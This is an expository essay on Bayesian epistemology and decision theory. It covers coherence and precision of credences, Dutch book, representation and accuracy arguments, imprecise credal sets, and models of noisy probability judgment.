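# Whether rational credences must be coherent and precise, and how agents without such credences can choose

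## Credences, coherence and precision

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain and no rain equally likely. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose without knowing how things will turn out, combines credences with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent values each outcome. In its standard form, called Bayesian, a rational agent has one exact credence in every proposition under consideration, and these credences obey the laws of probability. Hardly anyone has such credences, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this is a failing and how people without them should choose.

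Three axioms define what it means for credences to fit together. No credence is negative, and a proposition that is true in every possible case has credence 1. When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. Credences are coherent if some probability distribution, meaning an assignment of numbers that obeys all three axioms, includes them all. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes a strict form, on which anyone with credences in two propositions must also have one in their conjunction, from a weaker form that allows gaps as long as someone could fill them without changing the existing credences. The definition used here matches the weaker form.

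In an example from the same entry, an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. These credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.05 instead of 1. Incoherence is harder to spot in credences of 0.6 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.05 in both together. They require "A or B" to have a probability of 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.05, but no probability can exceed 1. Defenders of probabilism argue that an agent with incoherent credences is open to bets that jointly guarantee a loss, and that some coherent credences would be more accurate whatever happened.

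### Expected utility and learning

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would bring it:

EU(option) = Σ p(state) × u(option in that state)

The standard rule is to choose an option that maximizes this sum. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) works through the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when there may be rain, sunshine or umbrella muggers.

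| | Rain (0.2) | Shine (0.7) | Umbrella muggers (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Leave it | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.2 − 0.7 − 1 = −1.5, and leaving it has −1, so the agent should leave it. This result depends almost entirely on the credence in muggers. If that credence is m, rain stays at 0.2 and sunshine gets the rest, then taking the umbrella has expected utility −0.6 − 9m, which exceeds −1 whenever m is below about 0.044.

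The standard rule for learning is conditionalization. The agent lowers to 0 its credence in every possibility that the new evidence rules out, and scales up the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The new credence in X after learning E is p(X and E) / p(E), provided that p(E) was above 0. Suppose the agent learns that the police have caught the muggers. Its credences in rain and shine rise from 0.2 and 0.7 to about 0.22 and 0.78, still in the ratio of two to seven. The expected utilities become −0.56 for taking the umbrella and −1.11 for leaving it, so the agent should now take it.

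### Imprecise credences

Few people could explain why their credence that there are muggers nearby is 0.1 and not 0.09. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of global mean surface temperature rising by more than four degrees by 2080. If a credence of 0.75 seems about right, why not 0.75001, or 0.7497? One response is to represent a credence by a range instead of a single number. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, imagines someone whose credence that it will snow in London on a New Year's Day years from now is the range from 0.1 to 0.4, and whose credence that it will snow there at midsummer is the range from 0.01 to 0.05.

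A credal set represents an imprecise state of belief more fully than a range, which only summarizes it. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent one agent's opinions. It is often pictured as a committee whose members each have precise credences. The agent holds the opinions that all the members share and has no settled view where they differ. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest credence any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest (or the limit of the members' credences, if no member's credence is exactly at that end of the range).

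Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent's credal set contains one distribution for each value in that range. The probability of tails then also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. Each distribution's probability for tails is 1 minus its probability for heads, so none assigns 0.8 to both, but the two ranges alone don't capture this constraint. The lower probabilities of heads and tails sum to only 0.4, although every distribution assigns probability 1 to one or the other coming up. This shortfall is compatible with coherence because each distribution satisfies the probability axioms.

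An agent with a credal set learns by conditionalizing every member, and evaluates an option by its expected utility under every member, which can also give a range. If the credences in umbrella muggers in the set run from 0.02 to 0.1, with rain fixed at 0.2, the expected utility of taking the umbrella runs from −1.5 to −0.78, while leaving it has an expected utility of −1. Taking the umbrella is therefore better under some members and worse under others, and the agent needs a further rule to choose.

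Credences can therefore be precise without being coherent, and vice versa. Imprecise credences can be incoherent too, which is easiest to see with betting prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* treats a lower probability as the most an agent would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the proposition is true, and an upper probability as the least for which the agent would sell that bet. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti assumed that the two prices are equal, but in 1961 C.A.B. Smith let them differ. An agent who would pay up to 0.60 for a bet on heads and up to 0.60 for a bet on tails would pay 1.20 for a pair that returns exactly 1. These lower probabilities are incoherent, since no probability distribution gives at least 0.6 to both heads and tails. By the envelope theorem, lower probabilities are coherent exactly when they are the lowest values in some set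 of probability distributions.

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails | 0.75 in heads, 0.30 in tails |
| Imprecise | 0.2 to 0.8 in heads, with tails always 1 minus heads | at least 0.6 in heads and at least 0.6 in tails |

### Imprecision, incoherence, measurement error and noise

Observers can only infer a person's credences from what the person says and which bets they take. Hesitant or inconsistent answers can have four different causes. The person's credences may be imprecise, so that there is no exact number to report. They may be precise but incoherent. They may be precise and coherent, but the person or the interviewer fails to identify the exact number. Or the answers may vary randomly around a credence that doesn't change.

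The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished a credence whose exact value nobody has identified from one that has no exact value. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) called the first "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate". Most writers now call the second "imprecise", so his terms are easy to misread alongside later work. In a 1985 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that an agent's refusal to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than from confusion about their own mind.

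An agent with an imprecise credence can choose differently from one with a precise credence they cannot identify. In Levi's example, exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true, and there are three options. G1 pays $55 if H1 is true and loses $45 if H2 is. G2 does the reverse. R pays nothing either way. For an agent who values each dollar equally and has credence x in H1, G1 is worth 100x − 45 and G2 is worth 55 − 100x, so G1 beats R when x is above 0.45 and G2 beats R when x is below 0.55. Every value of x meets at least one of those conditions. An agent with a precise credence, even one they cannot identify, may therefore turn down one of the gambles in favour of R, but no value of x is consistent with turning down both in separate offers. On Levi's account, an agent whose credal set covers every value from 0 to 1 may turn down both, since R is better than G1 under some members of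 the set and better than G2 under others.

The test works only if x stays constant between the two offers. An agent whose credence was precise but rose from 0.44 at the first offer to 0.56 at the second would also refuse both.

Random variation can look like incoherence too. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts 2012) models a person who estimates an event's probability by counting the remembered episodes that contain it, and who misreads each episode with some small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d. When d is 0.1, the average estimate is 0.82 for a true proportion of 0.9, and 0.18 for a true proportion of 0.1. Misreadings that are equally likely in both directions thus pull estimates towards 0.5. For a proposition and its negation, the two distortions cancel, so the average estimates still sum to 1, although a single pair of estimates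 may not. With three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, the distortions do not cancel. If each outcome has a true proportion of one third, the average estimates are about 0.367 each and sum to 1.1.

One way to test this is to ask about A and about not-A many times, average the answers to each question and add the two averages. If the total stays at 1.05, this symmetrical kind of misreading cannot be the explanation. A total of 1 is weaker evidence for it, because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already explained such totals by supposing that people follow a special rule of thumb for complementary pairs. Costello and Watts also used a more demanding combination. They added the estimate for A to the estimate for B, then subtracted the estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". The axioms require a result of 0, and in their model the noise cancels on average. Across two experiments,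 combinations designed to cancel the noise came out close to what probability theory prescribes, even though the separate estimates were biased.

In the same model, noise could look like imprecision. With 100 remembered episodes and d at 0.1, repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.03, so an interviewer who kept asking about the event with proportion 0.9 would mostly hear numbers between 0.76 and 0.88. That band is a spread of noisy answers, not a credal set. More remembered episodes would narrow it but leave its centre at 0.82.

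Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, interpret similar data differently. Suppose someone at a village fair wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick. They remember or imagine a few throws, count the successes and failures, and add a constant β to each count to avoid becoming certain from a tiny sample. Say β is 1 and the sample is a single throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off. The estimate for a hit is 2/3, for a hit that knocks it off 2/3, and for a hit that leaves it standing 1/3. The last two should sum to the first, but they sum to 1. Drawing a fresh sample for each question adds further variation. The person's underlying model of the game is coherent, but the correction makes the estimates more accurate at the loss of coherence. For simple events, conjunctions and disjunctions, the average answers are the same as under the Costello and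 Watts model, so those averages cannot settle whether the pull towards 0.5 is error or reasonable caution. According to *Noise in Cognition*, small samples also depend on their starting point, and averaging repeated estimates will not remove a bias that every sample shares.

### What "rationality requires" can mean

Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. Writers in this field use "requires" in three ways, and whether rationality requires anything else of the agent depends on which one they mean.

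The coherence requirement can set a standard for an ideal agent with unlimited memory and computing power. Credences of 0.75 and 0.30 fall short of that standard, but it doesn't follow that the agent who has them should do anything about them now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "There ought to be no war" can be true even when a government ought to start a war that would end all others. Likewise, it may be that credences ought to be coherent even though a person who hasn't noticed a clash among hers has no obligation to remove it at once. Hughes goes further in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, arguing that whether a theory of rational belief offers usable guidance has no bearing on whether it is correct.

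The word "rational" can also be used to grade limited agents. If two credences should add up to 1, an agent whose credences are 0.75 and 0.30 exceeds that total by 0.05, and one whose credences are 0.9 and 0.8 exceeds it by 0.7. The first agent can be called more rational than the second, although neither meets the ideal standard. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* develops a theory of this kind. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, quotes Staffel as saying that the theory is purely evaluative and can't be used to work out how particular irrational thinkers should change their credences. Jackson finds that disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers.

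Jackson wants advice, but giving advice is a separate task from describing the ideal. The agent could restore coherence by cutting 0.75 to 0.70, by cutting 0.30 to 0.25, or by taking 0.025 off each, and the axioms do not favour any of these. Advice can even point away from the ideal. For example, a logic student might meet an unfamiliar formula that is a tautology, true in every possible case. The coherent credence is 1, but many people would think better of a student without a proof who settles on 0.5 than of one who leaps to certainty.

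Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* explains how such verdicts can be true together. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both judgments rely on the same ranking of outcomes, but the second holds fixed that she will be late. Carr thinks ideal and non-ideal judgments about belief are related in the same way, because only the non-ideal ones hold a person's cognitive limits fixed. Carr also warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better. Kerry gains nothing by speeding to arrive at half past six, because the library will already be shut.

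Disputes about precision have the same ambiguity. Defenders of precise credences generally attribute the vagueness of actual opinions to limited computing power and self-knowledge. Their opponents think an agent free of both limits could still lack a precise credence if the evidence were poor.

Orthodox Bayesians hold that rational credences are both coherent and precise. Advocates of imprecise credences hold that thin evidence permits, or on some versions requires, a rational agent to have a credal set with many coherent members. Staffel and others keep coherence as the ideal and hold that limited agents do better the closer they come to it. The most radical view is that rationality does not require coherence at all.

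## The view that rational credences are coherent and precise

Orthodox Bayesians have a third argument that rational credences are coherent, besides those from sure loss and from accuracy. It starts from an agent's preferences. The example throughout is an agent with credence 0.5 in a proposition H and 0.3 in its negation, which sum to 0.8 instead of 1.

### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own credences, that together lose money in every possible case. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A ticket on a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. One premise is that an agent with credence 0.5 in H regards $0.50 as a fair price for a ticket on H, whether buying or selling. The agent in the example will therefore sell a ticket on H for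 $0.50 and a ticket on not-H for $0.30, collecting $0.80. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays out $1 and loses $0.20 overall. The other premise is that credences are irrational if they allow a Dutch book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines a betting quotient as the amount a bettor loses if the proposition is false, divided by the total stake. Someone who pays $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true has a betting quotient of 0.5. By the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting quotients violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees one side a net loss.

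The proof has a case for each axiom. An agent with credence −0.1 in something would pay someone ten cents to take a ticket on it, and might also have to pay out on the ticket. An agent with credence 0.9 in a certain truth would accept $0.90 for a ticket that is sure to pay $1. For the axiom about sums, suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the agent has credence 0.3 in each but 0.5 in "A or B". It buys tickets on A and on B for $0.60 in total and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $0.50. If it wins on either of the first two tickets, it has to pay out the same amount on the third, so it loses ten cents whatever happens.

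The argument also depends on the converse, that coherent agents are safe from sure loss, because a danger everyone faced would be no reason to be coherent. Every bet has an expected value of zero at a coherent agent's own prices, and so does any finite bundle of such bets. A bundle that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such bundle exists.

Credences in two propositions can be incoherent even if neither proposition is the negation of the other. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, imagine three friends in 2018 discussing whether NASA's next Mars rover will launch and whether it will land. One has credences of 0.4 in a launch and 0.3 in a landing, and another has 0.9 and 0.6. The third has 0.4 in a launch and 0.6 in a landing, although the rover cannot land without launching. He would sell a $100 bet on the launch for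 $45 and buy a $100 bet on the landing for $55, which leaves him $10 down. He can win the second bet only if he loses the first, so he loses at least $10 whatever happens. He shares each of his credences with a friend whose credences are coherent, so the fault must lie in the combination.

The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent agents can also be guaranteed a gain. If $0.50 and $0.30 are fair prices, the agent in the main example should be as willing to buy the two tickets as to sell them. Buying both costs $0.80 and brings in $1, for a sure gain of $0.20. In general, switching sides on every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, so every incoherent agent has a set of bets, each fair by its own credences, that guarantees a profit. No coherent agent has such a set. Why should the possible loss count against incoherence more than the possible gain counts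 in its favour?

Hájek repairs the argument by replacing "fair" with "fair or favourable". A coherent agent with credence 0.5 in both H and not-H would gladly pay $0.40 each for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true and a ticket that pays $1 if H is false, and would be sure to gain $0.20. So coherent agents can also make sure gains from acceptable bets, but only incoherent agents can suffer sure losses from them, because a coherent agent gives every fair or favourable bet an expected value of zero or more.

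This repair does not address the link between credences and prices. Suppose the agent uses its two credences as weights to calculate the expected value of selling the ticket on H for $0.50. It would lose $0.50 if H is true and gain $0.50 if H is false, so the sum is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.10, and it should refuse. The same calculation for selling the ticket on not-H at $0.30 gives −0.06, so it should refuse that too. Its break-even prices are $0.625 and $0.375, which are its credences divided by 0.8, and they sum to $1. An agent who calculates this way avoids the loss even though its credences are incoherent.

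That escape is less secure when there are more possibilities. In an example from Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), someone has credence 1/3 in each of three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, but credence 3/4 in "the second or the third". If this person weighs the three hypotheses separately, a ticket that pays $1 if the first is true is worth about 33 cents. If they weigh "the first" against "the second or the third", it is worth 4/13 of a dollar, or about 31 cents. They value the same ticket differently depending on how they divide the possibilities. Ramsey, and later the philosopher Brian Skyrms, thought that this kind of inconsistent valuation is the real fault a Dutch book reveals, and that the lost money is a side effect.

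Joyce accepts that reading but objects that an inconsistency in how an agent values bets is a fault in its preferences, whereas probabilism is a thesis about belief. The fact that incoherent credences are expensive doesn't show that they are badly supported, just as a reward for believing something doesn't show that it is true.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, argues that vulnerability to a Dutch book indicates a fault in the agent's beliefs. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Ramsey and de Finetti, that having a credence consists in having certain betting preferences. Even an agent with beliefs but no preferences would be making a mistake if it were more confident in P than in "P or Q". On Christensen's account, a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, which means that it justifies the agent in judging them fair, other things being equal. The agent might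 still refuse a bet at those odds because it dislikes risk or because losing money would hurt more than winning would help. Christensen argues that if someone could work out how to exploit a set of odds for a sure profit without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with the odds. If one set of beliefs sanctions all those odds, something is also wrong with the beliefs, whether or not any bookmaker exists to exploit them.

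A sure loss can indicate irrationality only if a single set of beliefs sanctions all the bets. Easwaran and Stern quote a case of Christensen's in which a husband has credence 0.25 in rain and his wife has 0.5. He accepts a bet that wins $1 if it stays dry and loses $3 if it rains, and she accepts one that wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it stays dry. Together they are sure to lose $1, yet neither need be irrational.

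Christensen does not regard this as a conclusive proof. Its weakest step is the move from separate bets to the package. The agent's credences sanction $0.50 for one ticket and $0.30 for the other, but they sanction $0.80 for the pair only if we also assume that fair prices add up. Anyone who doubts that credences in exclusive propositions should add up has a reason to doubt that assumption too.

### Representation theorems

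A representation theorem derives an agent's credences from their preferences, without assuming that credences determine prices. Ramsey sketched such a theorem in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known version in 1954.

Savage's axioms include completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, and transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. If two options have the same outcome in some state of the world, that outcome must not affect which option the agent prefers. The size of a prize must not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. Savage also makes a richness assumption, that the agent has preferences about events fine enough to divide the possibilities into as many small parts as the proof requires. Axioms of this kind imply that the agent ranks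 options by expected utility, calculated from exactly one probability distribution and a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

A lottery illustrates how completeness leads to a single number. Suppose an agent can bet on H or bet that a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 will be red, and both bets have the same prize. The agent prefers to bet on H when few of the balls are red, and on the urn when many are. Completeness rules out any range in between where the agent neither prefers one bet nor is indifferent between them. If the agent switches from H to the urn between 59 and 61 red balls, its credence in H lies between 0.59 and 0.61. An urn of 1,000 balls narrows this range, and as the number of balls increases without limit, the range shrinks to a single number.

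Without the completeness axiom, an agent could prefer betting on H to betting on a red draw when the urn holds up to 40 red balls, prefer the bet on red when it holds 70 or more, and in between neither prefer one bet nor count them as equally good. Every credence in H from 0.4 to 0.7 is compatible with this agent's choices. A theorem without that axiom would yield a set of probability distributions instead of one. Precision in this argument therefore comes from an axiom about preference, and defenders of the argument have to explain why a rational agent must rank every pair of options.

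The theorem shows only that an agent who satisfies every axiom can be represented as having coherent credences. The agent with credences 0.5 and 0.3 is a counterexample to the stronger claim that such an agent must actually have them. Suppose it ranks options whose outcomes depend only on H by weighting the utilities with those two numbers. An agent with credences 0.625 and 0.375 who maximizes expected utility would rank the options identically, because each of its expected utilities is the first agent's total divided by 0.8. Their choices among these options therefore couldn't distinguish the two agents. The theorem shows that only one probability distribution fits an agent's preferences if the agent maximizes expected utility, but this doesn't exclude incoherent credences combined with some other rule.

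One way to close this gap is to deny that there is any further fact about what the agent believes. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) describes such a view, interpretivism, on which an agent's credences are whichever ones best explain and rationalize its behaviour. If coherent credences do this best, the agent has them. Christensen's believer without preferences is a problem for this view, since its behaviour would leave nothing to interpret. The view may also undermine precision. Carr reports an argument by Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson that a finite creature's dispositions never single out one probability distribution, so many fit equally well. Carr finds the argument compelling but thinks nothing follows from it about what evidence requires.

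The axioms are also open to challenge. Transitivity seems rationally required, but it is hard to see why it would be irrational to lack preferences between thousands of artificial gambles. The theorem also does not determine which credences people have if their choices violate the axioms.

### The argument from accuracy

De Finetti and Savage also devised a game in which incoherence costs money without anyone combining bets. In Joyce's description, a miser receives a dollar for naming a number for each proposition on a list. The miser then repays a penalty, in dollars, equal to the average squared distance between those numbers and the truth values, which are 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. If the miser names 0.5 for H and 0.3 for not-H, the penalty is 17 cents if H is true and 37 cents if it is false. Naming 0.6 and 0.4 would have reduced the penalty by a cent in either case.

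Joyce left out the money and treated the penalty as a measure of how inaccurate the credences are. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances, so a lower score is better. Brier's original version, like the game, takes the average instead.

| Credences in H and not-H | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

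The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, so it accuracy-dominates the agent's own credences. The agent can see this without learning anything about H.

We can see why this happens by plotting credence in H on one axis and credence in not-H on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest point on that line to (0.5, 0.3) is (0.6, 0.4), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.5, 0.3) to either truth equals the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) plus 0.02, the squared length of that path. De Finetti proved that for any finite list of propositions, too, if credences violate the axioms, the nearest coherent set scores better in every possible case.

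The argument has two premises. The first is that some such score measures what matters about credences, and the second is that it is irrational to have credences when others are sure to be more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) qualifies the second premise slightly, requiring that no further credences be sure to be more accurate than those alternatives. The first premise is more contentious, because the result depends on which score is used.

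Suppose inaccuracy were the sum of the plain distances from the truth instead of the squared ones. The agent's credences would then score 0.8 if H is true and 1.2 if it is false, the same as the coherent credences 0.6 and 0.4. No coherent pair would do better in both cases. The result is worse for probabilism when there are three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Credence 1/3 in each scores 4/3 whichever is true, while credence 0 in all three scores 1, so an incoherent set dominates a coherent one.

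Joyce excludes this measure by setting conditions that any reasonable one must meet. Inaccuracy must never be negative, must change continuously with the credences, and must grow without limit as they move away from the truth. It must depend only on the credences and on which propositions are true, by the same standard in every possible world. Moving one credence closer to the truth while the others stay the same must always reduce inaccuracy. If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a compromise halfway between them must be more accurate than either, and compromises equally far from halfway on either side must be equally accurate. Plain distance fails the halfway condition. Joyce defends this condition by arguing that it would be absurd if someone could lose accuracy by becoming more confident and then regain it by raising their confidence again by the same amounts.

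The conditions also exclude calibration, which is how closely each credence matches the proportion of truths among the propositions held with that credence. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Someone with credence 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated. Someone with credence 1 in both truths, 0.1 in one falsehood and 0 in the other is closer to the truth on every proposition but slightly less well calibrated.

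Later versions of the argument usually replace Joyce's list with strict propriety, the condition that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. Plain distance violates this condition, because someone with credence 0.6 in a proposition would expect an error of 0.48 from keeping that credence and 0.40 from raising it to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the measure is continuous and strictly proper, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The second half of this theorem corresponds to the converse of the Dutch book theorem.

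Joyce argued for strict propriety in a 2009 paper. He claimed that for any coherent credences there could be evidence to which they are the only rational response, and that they couldn't be if some alternative had at least as much expected accuracy, calculated with those same credences. A sceptic about probabilism might reply that this protects coherent credences but not incoherent ones. Hájek has criticized the argument, and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. Pettigrew also argues independently for strict propriety, starting from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the credences of someone who knows every truth.

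The choice of accuracy measure matters even among measures that satisfy the conditions. Suppose an agent with credences of 0.5 in H and 0.3 in not-H cares three times as much about the accuracy of the first as about that of the second, and weights the squared distances to match. The nearest coherent pair is then 0.55 and 0.45, which dominates the agent's credences on this weighted score. On the unweighted score, however, it is worse than the agent's credences if H is true, at 0.405 against 0.34. No pair beats the agent's on both scores whether H is true or false. An agent with one settled measure can therefore move to a pair that is definitely better. If the agent's notion of accuracy is vague between the two measures, its credences are dominated on every way of making the notion exact, but no replacement is better on all of them.

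The philosopher Ben Levinstein raises a different difficulty, that the importance of a proposition may depend on what the world is like. For example, facts about a person's well-being matter more to someone in a world where the two meet and fall in love. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the credence in H counts only if H is true, and the credence in not-H counts only if H is false. Credence 1 in both would then get a perfect score whether or not H is true. Measures of this kind are not strictly proper, so the argument for coherence fails for them.

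An agent's evidence can also conflict with the credences that would improve its accuracy. Suppose the agent knows that the objective chance of H is 0.5. It seems that the agent should keep its credence in H at 0.5 and raise its credence in not-H from 0.3 to 0.5. But this correction scores 0.5 on the Brier score whether or not H is true, which is worse than the agent's present credences if H is true. Every pair that beats the present credences in both cases has a credence in H above 0.5, and in the coherent pairs that credence lies between about 0.588 and 0.608. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have pressed this worry.

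A defender can answthat dominance exposes a flaw in the agent's credences without determining which credences it should adopt instead. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that accuracy alone explains the flaw, because the agent's evidence rules out the credences that dominate its current ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* offers a possible reply to critics who think the aim is to match credences to evidence. It collects accuracy arguments for further principles, including one linking credences to known chances. The hope is that meeting all the demands these critics base on evidence will also serve accuracy.

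### Precise credences and thin evidence

The Dutch book argument and the accuracy argument both assume that credences are precise. The first gives each ticket a single fair price for buying and selling, and the second scores exact numbers. The orthodox view therefore needs a separate account of how an agent with very little evidence can rationally have an exact credence. Joyce called the assumption that a person has an exact credence in every proposition a "useful fiction", and he has since become a prominent defender of imprecise credences.

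The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No single credence that the next item will be toothpaste stands out, and 0.44 seems no better supported than 0.78. Defenders of imprecision conclude that rationality requires a range of credences. Carr replies that ranges face the same difficulty, because the evidence seems to favour 0.2 to 0.8 no more than 0.2 to 0.80001.

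Carr considers three responses. The first is that rationality permits several ranges, but a defender of precise credences can equally say that it permits several numbers, which removes the reason for preferring ranges. The second is that rationality requires the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown. Since people almost never know the chances exactly, they would then have to be maximally imprecise about nearly everything. The third and most promising response is that the boundaries are vague. Some probability distributions fit the evidence well and others only slightly, so the distributions in the credal set should be weighted.

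In Carr's view, the imprecise account turns into a precise one at this point. The weights measure how compatible each distribution is with the evidence, but a rational agent already has opinions about what its evidence supports, and these can be ordinary precise credences. Suppose an onlooker has credence 0.25 that the evidence supports a credence of 0.4 in toothpaste, 0.5 that it supports 0.6, and 0.25 that it supports 0.8. Others represent this uncertainty by a range from 0.4 to 0.8, but here it is uncertainty about what it is rational to believe, and the onlooker can still have a single credence in toothpaste. Carr mentions, but does not rely on, a principle that this credence should be the weighted average, 0.6. When choosing a bet on toothpaste, the onlooker should use their single credence and ignore their doubts about whether it is rational.

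Defenders of imprecision often object that having an exact credence amounts to claiming information one does not have. Suppose a factory makes coins of every possible bias, and nobody knows the bias of a particular coin. The usual precise answer is to have credence 0.5 in heads and to spread one's credence evenly over the possible biases. Joyce complains that this implies an exact probability of 17/101 for fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. It would then be a mistake to bet on rolling a one with a fair die instead, even though the two probabilities differ by only 1/606. Carr agrees that ignorance about the coin does not justify such a fine judgment, but says the agent can have the credence while doubting that its evidence supports exactly that number.

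A credence of 0.5 in heads also differs from the belief that the coin is fair, since an agent can have that credence while being confident that the coin is biased in one direction or the other. Carr argues that an exact credence reveals how far the agent is disposed to rely on heads in reasoning and action, rather than any further fact about the coin.

The difference becomes visible when new evidence arrives. If the factory coin and a coin that the agent knows to be fair each land heads three times in a row, the agent's credence that the next toss will be heads stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. For the factory coin, it rises to 0.8 if the agent began with its credence spread evenly over the possible biases. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence does not easily shift it. Two credences can therefore be equal and equally precise while one rests on much less evidence, and this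 difference lies in what the agent believes about chances and how it would respond to further tosses.

Carr's proposal does not identify the right credence in the toothpaste case, and she says it shouldn't, because she thinks such evidence calls for suspending judgment about which credences are rational. The original complaint still partly applies, since the onlooker can't justify a weight of exactly 0.25 any more than a credence of exactly 0.6. Carr allows that an agent may also be uncertain whether those weights are rational, but adding layers of uncertainty doesn't justify any of the numbers.

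She answers that vague standards need not require vague attitudes. Suppose someone promises to pay £100 if a lecturer wears neon yellow trousers, and the trousers the lecturer wears are a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether the promiser owes the money, but nobody would conclude that they must pay in some indeterminate way. Likewise, if it is indeterminate which precise credence the evidence requires, it doesn't follow that the evidence requires an imprecise one.

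If this is right, an agent never has to give up precise credences because its evidence is thin. Carr's stated thesis is that precise credences are always permissible, which is weaker than the orthodox claim that rationality requires them. Her thesis doesn't imply that an agent is irrational if it declines to settle on a number for the toothpaste. To show that such an agent is irrational, an orthodox Bayesian would have to appeal to the completeness axiom or show that the agent will choose badly. Elga tries to show the latter by describing two bets that together guarantee a gain, both of which the agent may turn down.

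## The view that thin evidence calls for imprecise credences

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that rational credences are precise, but he first presents the opposing case. He contrasts the stranger's bag with two easier cases. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern, an agent's credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. An agent with hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even should still clearly have a credence near 0.5. The agent watching the stranger has no theory about what such people carry, no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetry. It is natural to say that its credence that the next item will be toothpaste should be a range, such as 0.1 to 0.8.

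### The argument from unspecific evidence

The argument does not depend on human limitations. According to defenders of imprecision, even an agent with unlimited cognitive capacity would go wrong if it settled on 0.44 given the same evidence about the bag, because that evidence is too unspecific to support an exact number.

Levi and Joyce hold this view, as do the philosophers Mark Kaplan and Scott Sturgeon and the statistician Peter Walley. Walley considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Joyce holds that the credal set should contain the distributions that the evidence does not exclude. Sturgeon holds that precise evidence warrants a precise attitude, while fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy one. Lyon (2015) calls this the character matching principle in *Vague Credence*. He finds it very plausible and adopts it, but knows of no arguments for or against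 it.

If an agent with no relevant evidence divides its credence evenly among the possibilities, as a Bayesian might propose in reply, the result depends on how the agent lists them. In the toothpaste case, the list "toothpaste" and "something else" gives toothpaste a credence of 1/2, and adding "a jellyfish" lowers it to 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Chandler, with an example from climate science. A modeller knows only that ice stays in a certain cloud for between one and two hours. Spreading credence evenly over those times gives a probability of 1/2 that the ice stays for less than ninety minutes. The rate at which the ice falls is inversely related to the time, and spreading credence evenly over the rates instead gives a probability of 2/3. A credal set containing every distribution over the possible times does not favour either description.

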